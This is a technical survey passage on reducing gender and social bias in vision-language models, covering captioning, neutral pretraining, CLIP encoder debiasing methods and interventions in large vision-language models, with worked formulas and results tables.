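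This design does not remove any stereotypes in the labels. If annotators give "shopping" only as an answer about women, the adversary treats it like the answer "woman". The design therefore works worst for speculative questions, where annotators relied on their own ideas.

Parraga and colleagues describe a related criterion, conditional statistical parity, which requires an outcome to be equally common in different groups among people who share certain legitimate factors. For the job question, these might include a visible name badge or a stethoscope. A model could then answer "doctor" more often for men if more of the men showed such cues, but not because they were men. As with m(Q), people would have to choose the legitimate factors for each kind of question.

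### What researchers had tried by 2022

Parraga and colleagues reviewed 95 methods for reducing bias in vision and language models. Their summary lists only nine that combine vision and language, some of them in several categories.

| Family of methods | Combined vision and language work listed by 2022 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Vision-language encoders, personality assessment |
| Resampling the data | Personality assessment |
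| Causal methods | Attention for vision-language tasks |
| Changes to the training objective | Image search, a general information-theoretic method, the 2017 correction for bias amplification |
| Fair modules | Fair-VQA, captioning, personality assessment |
| Fine-tuning | Vision-language encoders |
| Prompting | Image generation |
| Changes to the vector space | Image search |
| Rule-based data changes, generated data, disentanglement, distillation | None |

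Fair-VQA is the only one of the nine designed specifically to make VQA answers fairer. The adversarial entries did not involve VQA. Many other papers studied bias in VQA, but most focused on language priors, which the survey treats as a "general" bias. Parraga and colleagues suggest that causal methods developed for language priors could be adapted for fairness. Counterfactual VQA offers one possible template, since a similar subtraction could remove the part of a score that comes from gender alone. Estimating that part would be harder, though, because a person's gender is much harder to separate from the rest of a photograph than a question is from an image.

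In their survey, Parraga and colleagues advise against building fairness into the main training of very large models, because these models serve many purposes and no single training run can satisfy every definition of fairness. They consider fine-tuning and prompting more promising.

Few studies have tested bias mitigation directly on VQA. The preprint *Bias Mitigation in Visual Question Answering* compares standard VQA models with versions that include bias mitigation, and considers gender, racial and geographical bias. This is the right kind of comparison, but one preprint is not enough to establish which methods work.

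A good test of a question-conditioned adversary would measure the accuracy gap and answer disparity on questions where gender should not matter, and check that accuracy had not fallen on questions about gender. Researchers would also need to train a new classifier to check for leftover gender information. Later work that did measure group differences in VQA used no adversary and took the simpler approach of continuing pretraining on gender-neutral text.

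## Methods from image captioning and gender-neutral pretraining

Captions usually mention the gender of the people in a photograph, so it is easy to count a captioning model's gender errors, such as writing "a man on a snowboard" under a picture of a woman. Researchers developed two opposite strategies for reducing these errors. One trains the model to judge gender from the person rather than the surroundings. The other, which Cabello and colleagues later tested on VQA, removes gendered words from the model's training text.

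### Training the model to look at the person

A captioning model writes one word at a time and gives each possible next word a probability. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a captioning model called Equalizer with two extra losses that apply wherever the human-written caption has "man" or "woman".

The confusion loss uses a copy of the image in which a flat colour covers the person. The model should then favour neither word:

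confusion loss = |P("woman") − P("man")|

The confident loss uses the original image. If it shows a woman, the loss is

confident loss = P("man") / (P("woman") + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If it shows a man, the two probabilities swap places.

If an image shows a snowboard and a covered rider, and the model gives "man" a probability of 0.7 and "woman" 0.1, the confusion loss is 0.6. It would be zero if both words had the same probability. If the rider is visibly a woman, and the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the confident loss is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. It would be 0.1 if the model gave "woman" 0.2, "man" 0.02 and "person" 0.78, so the model can still choose the neutral word when it is uncertain. The total loss is the ordinary captioning loss, plus ten times the confusion loss, plus the confident loss.

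The table compares Equalizer with an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same COCO images, which show about three men for every woman.

| Images and model | Right gender | Wrong gender | No gender stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary model | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Women, Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| Men, ordinary model | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Men, Equalizer | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

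Equalizer avoids some errors by writing "person" more often, but it is also more accurate about women when it does state a gender. Among captions that stated one, the share that got it wrong fell from 42% to 18% for women and rose from 5% to 7% for men. Showing the ordinary model as many women as men during training barely changed its overall error rate, which went from 12.83% to 12.85%.

Equalizer still relied on context to some extent. When Burns and colleagues covered the people in the test images, Equalizer mentioned men twice as often as women. They also covered small squares of each image in turn to find the one that most affected the gendered word. For images of men, that square lay on the person 40.4% of the time with the ordinary model and 51.1% with Equalizer.

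Newer models make few of these errors. Xiang and colleagues had six LVLMs caption 2,130 COCO photographs of one person each, with no examples in the prompt. The error rates for men and women differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, compared with about 30 points for the ordinary model in the table. However, they kept only photographs in which the person's gender was clear. The gaps were much larger when the same models had to choose between "his" and "her" for photographs of two people. One model's error rate was 45 points higher for women, and another's was 36 points higher for men.

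### Side effects on the rest of the caption

A model that gets the gender right may describe the person in a more stereotyped way. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) applied Equalizer's losses to another captioning model. Gender errors fell from 14.6% to 7.8%, but a leakage score rose from 1.4 to 6.8. This score compares how well a classifier can guess gender from the model's captions and from human ones when the gendered words are hidden. In one example, the original model described a woman with a baby elephant as a man. With Equalizer, the caption correctly said "woman", but wrongly described her as wearing a bikini and the elephant as a dog.

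Hirota and colleagues therefore trained a second model, LIBRA, to correct finished captions. They first made human-written captions more biased. In some, they swapped the gendered word to match the stereotype suggested by the rest of the sentence. In others, a language model replaced some words, and they kept the versions that made gender easier to guess. LIBRA then learned to restore the original caption from the image and the altered text.

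On the same captioning model, LIBRA lowered the leakage score to 0.4 and gender errors to 5.1%. The leakage score also fell in each of nine other models. Gender errors fell in seven of them but rose in the two that had made the fewest, from 3.0% to 4.6% and from 3.5% to 4.1%. In the first of these two, Hirota and colleagues found that LIBRA often got the gender wrong when the picture didn't show the person clearly. The original model may have predicted gender from objects such as skateboards, which usually gives the right answer on COCO.

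### Removing gender from the text

A caption usually mentions the person first, so "man" or "woman" can influence every word that follows. Bhargava (2019), in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, gives the example of "a man in a", which occurs 2,658 times in the COCO training captions and is followed by "suit" 433 times. A model trained on these captions wrote "a man in a suit and tie" for pictures with no suit or tie.

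Bhargava replaced the gendered words in the training captions with words like "person" and "youngster". A separate classifier then labeled an image crop containing only the person as "male", "female" or "indeterminate", and the system put the result back into the caption.

To see how this affected the rest of the caption, Bhargava compared the neutral model with an ordinary one after removing gender from both sets of captions. On the standard test images, their CIDEr scores, which measure similarity to human captions, were almost the same (0.915 and 0.910). Neutral training helped more on 182 images that went against the usual associations, such as women with snowboards and men knitting. CIDEr rose from 0.853 to 0.913 on the images of women and from 0.733 to 0.862 on the images of men. This supports the idea that gendered words distort the rest of a caption, although the set is small.

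The crop classifier correctly classified 83.3% of the women, compared with 66.3% for the ordinary captioning model, and the two were about equally accurate for men. The classifier had the advantage of human-drawn boxes around each person.

Removing a list of gendered words from the training captions doesn't necessarily remove gender from a model's output. *Fairness in AI Systems* (2023) reports that after "man" and "woman" were removed, the model began to write "male" and "female".

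A newer method, described by Yang, Ghosh and colleagues in *Masking Latent Gender Knowledge for Debiasing Image Captioning* (2024), changes the image features instead. They froze BLIP and trained a single matrix that transforms its image vectors before they reach the text decoder. They reversed the gradient for gendered words, as in adversarial training, and trained the system to write neutral words in their place. They report that this replaced more than 99% of gendered words, though by another measure in the paper the effect was about 95% of what a simple replacement rule achieves. BLEU-4, another measure of similarity to human captions, fell from 40.4 to 38.9 on all images and from 43.6 to 37.4 on images with people. Some of that loss is unavoidable because the human captions contain gendered words.

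### What these methods would need for VQA

Equalizer needs an outline of each person and a pair of opposing words. COCO provides the outlines, and the question "Is this a man or a woman?" contains the words, so Equalizer's losses could work almost unchanged for questions about gender. But if the photograph shows several people, the system must select which one to cover.

The losses are less suited to questions such as "What is this person's job?", where gender should not affect the answer. Covering the person would also hide legitimate evidence such as a uniform. "Doctor" and "nurse" need not be equally likely once the person is hidden, since the room may still contain useful clues.

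Adapting LIBRA to VQA would require training it on biased answers. A one-word answer such as "nurse" has no surrounding text that could reveal a stereotype, so a VQA version would also have to use the question. The method should suit the longer answers of LVLMs better, because these resemble captions.

Neutral text is the easiest to produce, but replacing gendered words with neutral ones turns "Is this a man or a woman?" into "Is this a person or a person?" A VQA system could send questions about gender to a separate classifier like Bhargava's. It could also use the matrix that Yang and colleagues trained and switch it off for those questions, as with an adversary.

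These difficulties may help explain why work on captioning came first. The project in *Fairness in AI Systems* began as an attempt to remove gender bias from VQA models but turned to captioning because VQA was still too hard.

### Gender-neutral pretraining for VQA

Cabello and colleagues avoided the problem with questions by changing only the captions used in pretraining. They used a word list to replace "woman" with "person", "sister" with "sibling" and "king" with "monarch". They then pretrained existing versions of LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP for one more epoch (one pass through a set of image-caption pairs).

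At the start of the epoch, the model received the neutral version of a caption with probability 0.15. This probability rose steadily to about 0.58 at the halfway point and 1 at the last step. The researchers raised it gradually because they feared that starting with only neutral captions would make the model forget what it had learned. The learning rate fell over the same period, so neutral captions were most common when each training step changed the model least.

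They then fine-tuned the models on four datasets. VQA v2.0 and GQA are both for VQA. In NLVR2, the model decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. Flickr30K is for retrieval, where the model finds the image that matches a caption or the caption that matches an image.

#### Overall accuracy and the effect of longer training

The table shows test accuracy before and after the extra epoch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result was correct.

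| Model | VQA v2.0 | GQA | NLVR2 | Finding images | Finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, original | 70.3 → 71.6 | 59.4 → 59.3 | 74.5 → 74.5 | 53.0 → 53.9 | 61.1 → 66.2 |
| LXMERT, trained on web images | 67.2 → 68.1 | 55.4 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 70.0 | 54.4 → 50.2 | 59.5 → 57.4 |
| ALBEF, neutral COCO captions | 74.4 → 74.1 | 58.4 → 57.3 | 82.4 → 52.3 | 85.9 → 85.5 | 95.1 → 95.4 |
| BLIP | 75.3 → 75.2 | 58.1 → 58.3 | 79.7 → 79.3 | 87.5 → 86.9 | 96.7 → 96.2 |

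ALBEF collapsed on NLVR2 because fine-tuning failed, and fifteen attempts with different random seeds did not fix it. A version that received neutral web captions scored 81.0.

Cabello and colleagues also trained the models for an extra epoch on the original captions, to separate the effect of neutral text from that of longer training. They concluded that the original LXMERT improved mainly because it trained for longer. Neutral captions therefore seem to have had little effect on overall VQA accuracy. They describe this comparison only in words and report no accuracy gaps for the models trained longer on the original captions.

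#### Accuracy gaps between groups

Cabello and colleagues sorted questions by wording into those about men, those about women and neutral ones, which use words such as "person" or "child". They defined the gap as the difference in accuracy between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups.

Their discussion of LXMERT contradicts itself. It describes a small increase in the gap on VQA v2.0, then a reduction of 4.5 points. The last column below is calculated from each group's accuracy on the validation set, as given in the appendix.

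| Model on VQA v2.0 | Men | Women | Neutral | Largest gap | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, original | 77.5 | 76.3 | 72.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| After neutral captions | 79.6 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| LXMERT, trained on web images | 68.4 | 66.5 | 62.4 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| After neutral captions | 70.3 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| ALBEF | 76.0 | 75.0 | 75.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After neutral COCO captions | 76.0 | 74.9 | 75.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
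| BLIP | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| After neutral captions | 76.4 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The gap for the original LXMERT fell from 4.8 to 1.5 points because accuracy on neutral questions rose by 6.6 points. But the gap between men and women grew slightly, from 1.2 to 1.5 points. The LXMERT model trained on web images shows the same pattern.

One plausible explanation is that the extra captions contained the word "person" far more often, so LXMERT got better at questions that use it. Longer training could also have helped. Without group results for the ordinary extra epoch, the two effects can't be separated.

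ALBEF and BLIP changed by at most 0.2 points. The validation set has 20,000 questions about men and 9,498 about women, so each gap between the two groups has a standard error of up to about half a point. These results are not good evidence that neutral pretraining made the models treat men and women more equally.

Results on the other tasks were mixed:

- **GQA:** The largest gap grew for BLIP, from 2.0 to 2.6 points, and for both LXMERT models, but shrank for every version of ALBEF. The original LXMERT had already trained on GQA's validation questions, so its results there say little.
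- **NLVR2:** BLIP's gap grew from 6.0 to 10.9 points, but the test had only 91 sentences about men and 99 about women.
- **Retrieval:** For finding images, the gap shrank in five of the seven neutral versions. For finding captions, it shrank in three and grew in four, although the paper reports a reduction in most models for both.

Because the groups depend on wording, a model could also answer "What is this person's job?" differently for men and women without affecting the measured gap between them. The questions about men are different from those about women, so some of the gap may come from one set being harder.

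### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

Cabello and colleagues also asked whether reducing the bias measured in a pretrained model (intrinsic bias) reduces the bias measured in its behaviour on a final task (extrinsic bias).

To measure intrinsic bias in LXMERT and ALBEF, they gave each model an image and its caption with the gendered words and pronouns blanked out, as in "A ___ walking ___ dog". They then calculated task-to-attribute amplification, which shows whether nouns such as "skateboard" push the model towards one gender more than the data does. For extrinsic bias, they measured attribute-to-task amplification in the answers after fine-tuning. The results for the original LXMERT, with the extrinsic figures averaged over six fine-tuning runs, were:

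| Measure | Before neutral captions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic amplification, COCO captions | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| Extrinsic amplification, VQA v2.0, men | −0.031 | −0.030 |
| Extrinsic amplification, VQA v2.0, women | −0.050 | −0.054 |
| Largest accuracy gap, VQA v2.0 | 4.8 points | 1.5 points |

Intrinsic amplification fell almost to zero, but the change in extrinsic amplification was no larger than the variation between runs. The accuracy gap shrank considerably even though amplification in the answers stayed about the same. After training on gender-neutral COCO captions, amplification on GQA fell in ALBEF and rose in BLIP. Cabello and colleagues conclude that intrinsic bias, extrinsic bias and accuracy gaps are independent of one another.

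The evidence shows that one of these measures can't substitute for another, but not that they are independent. The study covers only a few models and doesn't report a correlation between the measures. The intrinsic and extrinsic scores also measure opposite directions of amplification, which can differ within a single model. LXMERT's near-zero intrinsic score means only that the model, which originally weakened the associations in the captions, now reproduced them almost exactly.

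Apart from the repeated LXMERT runs, most results come from a single run, so small changes may be due to chance. The gender labels come from text, and on COCO they agreed only 66.3% of the time with labels from people who had looked at the images. All the data is in English. Replacing gendered words would be harder in German or Spanish, where gender affects the grammar of the whole sentence.

### Why fine-tuning may matter

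Fine-tuning can teach a model new associations, which may hide or replace the ones it learned in pretraining. Studies have found a much closer link between the two kinds of bias in models that are not fine-tuned.

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on retrieval without fine-tuning. To measure intrinsic bias, they checked whether the vector for each photograph of a face was closer to 25 positive words or 25 negative ones. To measure extrinsic bias, they had the model retrieve the 500 texts that best matched the photograph and calculated how positive these were on average. Across 114 such analyses, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.83. The test itself produces part of this correlation, because the model retrieves texts by the same vector similarity that the intrinsic measure uses.

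In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found a similar link in language models. They suspected that earlier studies had found little transfer partly because those studies measured the two kinds of bias differently, so they used the same measure for both. In sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, they recorded how much more often a model linked each occupation to "he" than to "she". The scores with and without a task prompt correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

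A high correlation means that the same occupations remained the most biased, but the amount of bias could still change. In the largest Llama 3 model tested, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with a prompt that had no examples. Prompting also doesn't change a model's parameters, so it is less surprising that the pattern persists than it would be after fine-tuning.

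## Debiasing shared image-text encoders

Many LVLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, reuse CLIP's image encoder. If that encoder links women with nursing, every LVLM built on it could inherit the link, and removing it once from the encoder would take less work than correcting each model separately. Ghate and colleagues found that bias in such encoders carries over closely to retrieval, which makes this approach look promising. But they did not test VQA, where a language model comes between the encoder and the answer.

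### How CLIP scores an image against a text

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each produces a single vector. The score for an image I and a text T is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

similarity(I, T) = E_i(I) · E_t(T) / (‖E_i(I)‖ × ‖E_t(T)‖)

Here E_i(I) is the image vector, E_t(T) is the text vector, and ‖ ‖ means length. If the vectors had only two numbers each, an image at (3, 4) and a text at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A text at (4, −3) would score 0.

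During training, a contrastive loss raises each image's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. The trained model can then find images by ranking their similarity to a query. It can also classify an image without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse" and choosing the closest. If the vector for "doctor" is closer to images of men than to images of women, a search for "doctor" will rank men first, even though the word doesn't specify a gender.

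### Measuring skew in retrieval

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, measured this tendency with a formula from earlier work on job-candidate searches at LinkedIn. For a group z and the k highest-ranked images,

Skew_z@k = ln(share of group z in the top k / target share)

MaxSkew@k is the largest skew for any group, and researchers usually average it over many queries. Suppose the target is equal numbers of men and women, and 631 of the top 1,000 faces are men. The skew is ln(0.631 / 0.5) = 0.233 for men and ln(0.369 / 0.5) = −0.304 for women, so MaxSkew is 0.233. Berg and colleagues found the same value for one version of CLIP, averaged over queries such as "a photo of a smart person".

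The highest possible score depends on the number of groups. With equal targets, it is ln 2 = 0.69 for two genders and ln 7 = 1.95 for seven racial groups. CLIP's race score of 0.549 therefore doesn't mean that its racial bias was more than twice its gender bias, although the paper suggests it was.

A score of zero is also unrealistic, because chance alone produces some skew. Random rankings would average about 0.02 for the top 1,000 of 11,000 faces, and about 0.07 for the top 100 of 1,000 images. Like other measures of independence, MaxSkew does not measure whether the results are relevant.

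### Prompt tokens trained against an adversary

Berg and colleagues left both of CLIP's encoders frozen and trained only two extra tokens, which are vectors placed before the words of a query. The method works as follows:

1. The system adds the two tokens to ten queries about people, which use adjectives such as "smart", "friendly" and "criminal".
2. CLIP calculates the similarity between each query and a photograph of a face.
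3. A small adversary receives only these ten scores and guesses the person's gender.
4. The tokens change to make the adversary's guesses worse, while the adversary trains to improve them.

Training adjusts the tokens to minimise

λ × L_itc − L_adv

L_adv is the adversary's loss, and L_itc is a contrastive loss on ordinary captioned photographs. Without L_itc, the tokens could defeat the adversary by making every image score the same. The researchers set λ to 0.05.

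With the adversarial loss alone, MaxSkew fell from 0.233 to 0.073, but the share of searches in which CLIP returned the right picture in the top five also fell, from 85.9% to 64.2%. With both the adversarial and contrastive losses, MaxSkew was 0.113 and the share was 88.5%. Training with only the contrastive loss raised the share to 90.6%, so debiasing still lowered it by about two points.

This method needs a gender label for every training face. The labeled faces came from the FairFace dataset, and training took about three hours on one GPU. Berg and colleagues tested the method on retrieval and zero-shot classification, but not on VQA.

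### DeAR subtracts a residual from the image vector

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, changed the image vector instead of the query. They trained a single matrix R to estimate the part of the vector that carries gender, race and age, then subtracted that part:

new vector = E_i(I) − R × E_i(I)

They first trained a classifier to predict the three attributes from CLIP's original vectors. They then froze it and trained R to minimise

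L = w₁ × L_recon + w₂ × L_conf − w₃ × L_class

L_recon is the distance between the old and new vectors, which keeps the change small. L_class is the classifier's loss, and L_conf is the highest probability it gives to any group. (The full version has separate terms for each attribute.)

Without L_conf, R could make the classifier call every woman a man and every man a woman with 99% confidence, which would still reveal each person's gender.

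The researchers used 86,700 FairFace images with labels for all three attributes. They trained the classifier for 10 epochs and R for up to 30. On the FairFace test images, gender MaxSkew fell from 0.29 to 0.17 for positive captions and from 0.36 to 0.14 for negative ones. The improvement was smaller on PATA, their own set of 4,934 web photographs that show people in context, where the scores fell from 0.13 to 0.10 and from 0.25 to 0.23. PATA's photographs are more like the images in VQA datasets, so these results are probably a better guide to DeAR's effect there.

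The method also removed some useful information. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object recognition test, fell from 58.1% to 55.8%, and its accuracy on facial expressions fell from 43.8% to 39.6%. R was trained against only one frozen classifier, and Elazar and Goldberg's experiments suggest that a newly trained classifier might still recover the attributes.

Seth and colleagues tested DeAR on image-text skew, object detection, and zero-shot classification of images and videos. They did not test it on VQA.

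### SANER learns from rewritten captions

DeAR is meant to remove gender from every image, and some other methods remove it even from a query like "a female doctor". *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is designed to remove gender only from text that doesn't mention it, and to do so without attribute labels.

They start with a caption such as "A woman is eating salad" and use word lists to write a neutral version, with "person", and two gendered versions, with "woman" and "man". A small network r then corrects the neutral caption's vector z:

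h = z + r(z)

The debiasing loss is the standard deviation of h's similarities to the gendered versions. If h's similarity is 0.96 to the "man" version and 0.90 to the "woman" version, the loss is 0.03. The loss is zero when the two similarities are equal. Two other losses keep the vectors of the original captions close to their old values and aligned with their images, which should preserve the meaning of a caption that says "woman".

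Training used 170,624 image-caption pairs from COCO and took five hours on one A100 GPU. The table compares gender MaxSkew on FairFace, multiplied by 100, for SANER and the prompt tokens.

| Type of query | Original CLIP | Prompt tokens | SANER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, such as "clever" | 22.9 | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| Occupations, such as "doctor" | 33.7 | 29.9 | 14.5 |
| Activities, such as "cooking" | 19.5 | 20.0 | 7.7 |

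The prompt tokens, trained on ten adjectives, helped little with occupations and not at all with activities. SANER, trained on varied captions, reduced the skew for adjectives, occupations and activities. For occupations, a skew score of 33.7 means that 70% of the top 1,000 results show one gender, and a score of 14.5 means that 58% do. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 65.4% to 65.2%.

Hirota and colleagues also put SANER's debiased text encoder into Stable Diffusion. The generated images were more balanced by gender, and prompts that specified a gender still always produced that gender. An earlier method, which removes the gender direction from all text, produced women for only 58% of the prompts that specified women. They tested SANER on retrieval, zero-shot classification and image generation, but not on VQA.

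### SFID replaces the features that predict gender

*A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024) proposes SFID. This method trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict gender from the encoder's vectors. It then finds the 50 vector positions (features) that the forest relies on most. SFID doesn't retrain the encoder or add a network to it.

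SFID replaces each of these features with its average over validation images that the forest could not classify confidently:

new value of feature j = average of feature j over low-confidence images

Suppose a feature averages about 0.8 for men, 0.2 for women, and 0.5 for ambiguous faces. SFID sets it to 0.5 for everyone. Replacing features with zeros or random noise would be simpler, but it can produce vectors unlike those the rest of the system normally receives. In a test with another image-text model, XVLM, noise lowered zero-shot accuracy from 55.7% to 42.9%, while SFID's averages lowered it to 53.7%. Zeros lowered it only to 54.7%, but did worse than the averages on retrieval.

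The forest needs gender labels, and those for images again came from FairFace. In one version of CLIP, retrieval skew fell from 0.172 to 0.074, which is about what a random ranking would give. Across 52 classes of people, the average gap between CLIP's recognition rates for men and women fell from 11.6 to 10.2 points, while accuracy stayed at about 52%.

The captioning results are more relevant to VQA because one captioning model passes CLIP's image vector to GPT-2, a language model. SFID barely changed the difference between this model's gender error rates for men and women (from 2.20 to 2.16 points, with an uncertainty of about 2 points). The METEOR score for caption quality fell from 34.6 to 32.1. So a clear improvement in retrieval did not produce a clear improvement in text generated from the same kind of encoder.

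| Method | What it changes | Labels for training | Tested on | VQA tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | Text query | Gender | Retrieval, zero-shot classification | No |
| DeAR | Image vector | Gender, race and age | Image-text skew, zero-shot classification, object detection | No |
| SANER | Text vector | None, but needs word lists | Retrieval, zero-shot classification, image generation | No |
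| SFID | Image vector, text vector or decoder | Gender | Zero-shot classification, retrieval, captioning, image generation | No |

### Why the methods do not transfer directly to VQA

The prompt tokens and SANER change only the text side of CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 sends the question straight to its language model and doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so neither method would change its answers. Hirota and colleagues note that extending SANER to models like LLaVA would require a debiasing layer for the image encoder, which they leave to future work.

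On the image side, DeAR and SFID change the one vector that summarises the whole picture, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses a separate vector for each of 576 patches. These patch vectors come from an earlier stage of the encoder and have 1,024 numbers each, compared with 768 in the summary vector, so DeAR's matrix and SFID's list of features would both have to be relearned. It is also unclear which labels to use for the patches, since a patch may show only a sleeve.

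Even a method that worked on patches would have the same problem in VQA as an adversary, because some questions can't be answered without information about gender. Berg and colleagues avoided this by choosing neutral queries in advance, but VQA users can ask anything. SFID partly solves the problem for image generation, because it can insert typical male or female features when the prompt specifies a gender. In VQA, the system would already need to know the person's gender to choose the right features.

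The language model also has its own associations. In Marin-Llobet and colleagues' tests, LVLMs labeled most hairdressers "male" when their gender wasn't visible. If an encoder hid gender perfectly, the language model would have no visual evidence of gender in any picture, so its answers could become the same for everyone and still follow a stereotype. The wording of a question could still reveal gender.

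Similarly, *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) reports that freezing the image encoder while training LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, made the model worse overall but hardly changed its reliance on language. This result concerns language priors rather than social bias, but it shows that some LVLM behaviors hardly depend on how the image encoder is trained.

### Does changing the encoder change an LVLM's answers?

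No one seems to have published a test that replaces an LVLM's image encoder with a CLIP encoder debiased by one of these four methods and compares the answers. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) covers both SFID and LVLMs such as LLaVA-1.6, but lists SFID as a method for CLIP.

The most direct evidence comes from An, Jang and colleagues (2026), *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. They changed the image encoder's output inside two LVLMs, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2, without retraining either model. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a feature vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. They call these numbers neurons.

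Training the autoencoder took 1.42 GPU hours and no attribute labels. The researchers then used labelled faces to find neurons that were active for nearly all women but not for men, or the reverse. They set the strongest ones to zero, reconstructed the vector, and mixed it with the original:

new vector = α × reconstructed vector + (1 − α) × original vector

To measure bias, they asked yes/no questions about the occupations, personality traits and skills of people in about 5,000 pictures. They counted the share of questions for which the probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women. The table shows this share for LLaVA-1.5, along with its score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning.

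| α | Questions with a gender difference | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 62% | 1,440 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 1,454 |
| 1 | 41% | 1,152 |

For InternVL2, the share fell by 40 to 50% with α at 0.6, but its score on the reasoning part of MME also fell, from 537 to 478. On a second test, where the right response to an ambiguous question is that the answer cannot be determined, InternVL2's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% for gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% for age.

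These results show that changing the encoder's output can change VQA answers, even with the same language model. They are weaker evidence that removing gender information caused the improvement. In a separate test on CLIP, with α at 1, gender skew fell from 18.8 to 10.5 when An and colleagues switched off the gender neurons, but it also fell to 10.6 when they switched off random ones. Almost all of the reduction therefore came from passing the vectors through the autoencoder. For age, the choice of neurons mattered, since skew was 72.7 with the selected neurons switched off and 90.1 with random ones switched off.

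If the same is true in the LVLMs, the model may treat men and women more similarly because it receives less detailed visual information. InternVL2's probabilities of "yes" also became more alike across questions, which fits this explanation. A classifier could still predict gender from the mixed vectors 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the originals, so the method left gender information available to the language model.

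In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) compared the image and language sides of models by training one and freezing the other. They fine-tuned CLIP and PaliGemma 2, an LVLM from Google, on captioned photographs of celebrities who didn't fit gender stereotypes, then tested whether the models could identify the gender of people at work. In CLIP, training the image encoder reduced the accuracy gap more than training the text encoder did. On pictures of two people, the gap was 8 points after training the image encoder and 17 after training the text encoder.

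PaliGemma 2 showed the opposite pattern. The table gives its accuracy on pictures of one person.

| Part trained | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Image encoder | 42% | 39% | 3 points |
| Language model | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

Training the image encoder nearly closed the gap, but only by making the model less accurate than chance for both groups. Training the language model closed the gap and raised accuracy. Kavuri and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma 2's language model is more biased than its image encoder, and suggest this may be because it is larger, with 2.5 billion parameters compared with 0.5 billion. But the large rise in accuracy suggests that the language model mainly learned to do the task. The test also consists of direct questions about gender, so it doesn't measure whether either kind of training would stop the model from calling a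 female doctor a nurse.

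## Reducing bias in large vision-language models

Debiasing the image encoder does not remove the language model's own associations, so researchers have also intervened elsewhere in LVLMs. Some edit the model's internal vectors while it answers or combine several predictions into one. Others retrain the model or change the prompt.

### Projecting out an attribute direction

The simplest edit is projection. If h is a feature vector and d is an attribute direction of length 1, the dot product h · d measures how far h extends along d. Projection subtracts that part:

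h′ = h − (h · d) d

A common way to find d is to subtract one group's average vector from the other's and scale the result to length 1. Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first is 0.4 for women and −0.4 for men, and the second is 1 for long hair and 0 for short hair. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men have long hair, the averages are (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.4, 0.2). The difference is d = (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1.

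| Person | h | h · d | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, long hair | (0.4, 1) | 0.92 | (−0.34, 0.45) |
| Woman, short hair | (0.4, 0) | 0.32 | (0.14, −0.19) |
| Man, long hair | (−0.4, 1) | 0.28 | (−0.62, 0.83) |
| Man, short hair | (−0.4, 0) | −0.32 | (−0.14, 0.19) |

Men and women now have the same average vector, (−0.24, 0.32). But the four rows still differ, so a new classifier could learn to identify everyone's gender. Choosing d = (1, 0) would erase the first number, but hair length alone would still give the right gender 80% of the time. Erasing hair length too would leave the model unable to answer questions about hair.

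Real features overlap in the same way. When An and colleagues switched off neurons linked to age in CLIP's image encoder, gender skew fell to 9.2, lower than when they switched off the gender neurons. They found that 40% of the age neurons also favoured one gender.

#### Fewer mentions of race and appearance

Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Large Vision-Language Models by Ablating Protected Attribute Representations*, used projection to stop LLaVA-1.5 from commenting unnecessarily on people's race or physical appearance. They averaged the model's activations over 1,000 synthetic images with a prompt that led it to mention such an attribute, then subtracted the average for ordinary prompts and images. They tried the 32 resulting directions on five examples, kept the most effective, and removed it from every layer as the model wrote its answer.

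Mentions of these attributes fell by 62% in a hand-checked count of word pairs and by 57% in GPT-4o's evaluation. The race direction came from synthetic images but also worked on COCO photographs. GPT-4o rated 64.3% of the responses to those photographs as matching the image, compared with 64.5% before.

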